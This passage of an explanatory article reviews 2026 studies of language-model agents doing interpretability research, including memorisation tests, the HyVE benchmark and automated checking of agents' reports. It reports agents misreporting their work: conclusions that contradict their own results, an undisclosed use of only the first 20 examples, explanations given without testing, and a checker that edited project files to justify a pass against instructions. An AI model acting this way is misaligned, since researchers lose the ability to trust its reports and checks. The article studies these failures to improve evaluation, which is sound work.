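The score may have missed part of what the agent did better. For example, the agent replaced Mary and John with a company and its client to test whether a head responded to grammar or to the idea of people giving things. A researcher would value this test, but the judge received only the final explanation.

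Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their roles. It had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism.

To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, the researchers mixed its results with shuffled ones:

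noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If a head's real attention to "Mary" is 0.8 and the shuffled value is 0.1, mixing the two equally (α = 0.5) gives 0.45, which may still stand out from the values for other words. Accuracy hardly changed at low noise levels and fell substantially when α rose above 0.7. Claude therefore relied on the results to some extent, but the researchers can't tell whether it handled moderate noise by recognizing the real pattern in the noisy results or by remembering the answer.

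The published answers were not always right either. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. A judge that relies on the published label would still mark the agent down for questioning it.

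Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the heads, and a silhouette score then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to heads in the same group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.2. On the Mary and John circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups −0.28. The agent had found some real structure, but less than the human researchers had. The check applies only to the grouping, so a well-formed group could still have a wrong description.

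### Most failures came when agents tested their ideas

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small artificial circuits to avoid these problems. Each circuit comes from a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of letters so far that were "x". The researchers therefore know what each of the 163 components does, and agents are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

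Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three proposals in all. The researchers ran it with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
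| Quality of its description, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans, 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. There were only five categories, and 72 of the 163 components belonged to the same one, so an agent that always chose that category would have scored 44 per cent.

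The three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but had more trouble testing them. In one run, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. Its planned test altered the component at the spam words without checking whether it used information from earlier words. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed. If HyVE ran out of attempts, it kept its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, which a hurried reader could mistake for a confirmed one.

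AuditBench's agents, by contrast, struggled to form the right hypothesis, probably because they had to search for an unknown fault among everything a model might do. HyVE started with a component and examples of the task. The home user's question falls between these two cases, since she knows the behaviour but not which components produce it.

An explanation can also be right without having been tested. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task in about 77 per cent of cases, as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed the activations, and in 4 it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. Such guesses are often right for a small program that reports a fraction, but a guess about why an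 assistant prefers a shop could be wrong and sound just as convincing.

The researchers then tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, although it had given the best descriptions of the artificial circuits. It often described a signal that merely accompanied the answer as its cause. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a good benchmark score may not carry over to a real model.

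None of these studies tested a model from the second half of 2026. Newer models should make fewer programming errors, which would help most where good plans failed because of bad code. It is less clear that they would choose better tests. Claude Code's 16 cases without an intervention occurred because the agent had not done the experiment, not because of programming errors.

### When the report contradicts the results

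*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents write about their experiments. It covered 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated published work, and the other half answered open questions. MechEvalAgent, an automated checker built on Claude Code, read each project and reran its code.

In one replication of the Mary and John study, the agent's report claimed strong support for its circuit. Its code had computed

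retention = score of the circuit / score of the full model × 100

and returned −4.2 per cent. A circuit that accounts for the behaviour should come close to 100. If the full model gives "Mary" a lead of 3.0 over "John", this circuit gives "John" a lead of about 0.13. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents write such conclusions because they remember the published study.

Another agent proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions and called it important, but removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Because the shortcut made the result look worse, the agent was probably careless rather than trying to exaggerate its findings.

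Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers missed. One of the 20 it missed was a score of +0.13 that came from a single translation task, although the report presented it as support across the whole task. The reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually checked an agent's project in under 30 minutes.

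The comparison favours the checker somewhat. The checker examined each project three times, and a problem counted if any run reported it, while only one person reviewed each project. The reviewers also helped write the study. Early versions of the checker sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although they were instructed not to, so the researchers had to restrict the checker's access.

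The full checker, which could run code, agreed with the reviewers on more than 80 per cent of its verdicts, while versions that could only read agreed on about 45 per cent. This suggests that reading an agent's report is not a reliable way to judge its work. Problems were common in the human projects too, and more than 90 per cent of all the projects had at least one fault that affected whether others could reproduce them.

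### Agents do better when they can keep score

Lin and colleagues also presented MechInterp-Replication, which Zach Goldfine built while taking a course in interpretability research. A user names a paper and an open-weight model in a short instruction to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agent then repeats the study and submits the results for others to inspect. Goldfine used it to draft a replication of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, this time on six models with one to nine billion parameters each.

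A learner can use such a harness to produce a replication without writing the experiments. Neuronpedia's developers hoped to see the harness's results compared with replications by people, but this comparison was still only planned in April 2026. An agent that repeats a published study also has the expected result in advance, as the agent with the −4.2 per cent circuit did.

David Chanin instead gave Claude a task with a clear score. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), he describes letting it experiment with SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial data has a known list of features, so Claude could measure after each change whether its SAE detected those features better. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Chanin then occasionally guided Claude, mostly by editing its list of ideas to try.

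A reader of *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* pointed out that the Llama Scope project had already used one of the techniques, changing the number of active features during training. Another reader's agents had reached a score of 0.989 with a different method. Chanin suspects that many of the high scores come from fitting this dataset too closely, and planned to test the SAEs on varied versions of it. Because the data is artificial, even a genuine improvement might not help with a real model.

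Anthropic reports a similar success on another scored task, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker teacher. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The home user has no comparable score, and Anthropic notes that most alignment research doesn't either.

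### Could the home user spot a wrong report?

Suppose she gives a programming agent her assistant, the hundred ties and the published SAE. It reports that the assistant picks Marlow because it considers Marlow reliable. None of these studies asked non-specialists to look for errors in such a report, but the known failures suggest which ones she could catch:

| Error | Where she could see it | What she would need to know |
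|---|---|---|
| The conclusion contradicts the main number | In the report | That 100 per cent means full retention and 0 means none |
| The agent never intervened on the model | In its code or log | What an intervention looks like |
| The agent used only the first 20 prompts | In one line of code | Basic Python |
| Random features have as much effect | In the control, if there was one | Why the control matters |
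| The contrast tested familiarity | Nowhere | That familiarity is another explanation |

She could catch the first three with patience and a programming tutorial. She could also ask the agent to list, for each claim, which experiment tested it and what result would have refuted it. A second agent could rerun the code and compare the results with those in the report.

She could also adapt Haklay and colleagues' noise test by shuffling the feature strengths among the prompts and giving the altered files to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the first one's conclusion. If the second agent also reports that the assistant considers Marlow reliable, the first agent's explanation probably came from what agents expect about shops and not from her data.

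She could also ask the agent to predict the assistant's choices in twenty new ties, and then test those predictions in her chat window. This takes no knowledge of the model's internals. However, the possible explanations have to lead to different predictions for the new ties. Marlow should beat an unknown shop whether the model favors reliability or familiarity. A famous shop with a reputation for late parcels would help her tell the two apart, because a model that favors familiarity should still rate it highly.

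She might not think of that shop herself, but an agent might. Haklay and colleagues required their agent to state several hypotheses in every round. She could similarly ask hers for five other reasons why an assistant might prefer Marlow, with a pair of offers to test each one. The agent might list familiarity, an idea her checklist could not supply, but if it doesn't, she has no way of knowing that the list is incomplete.
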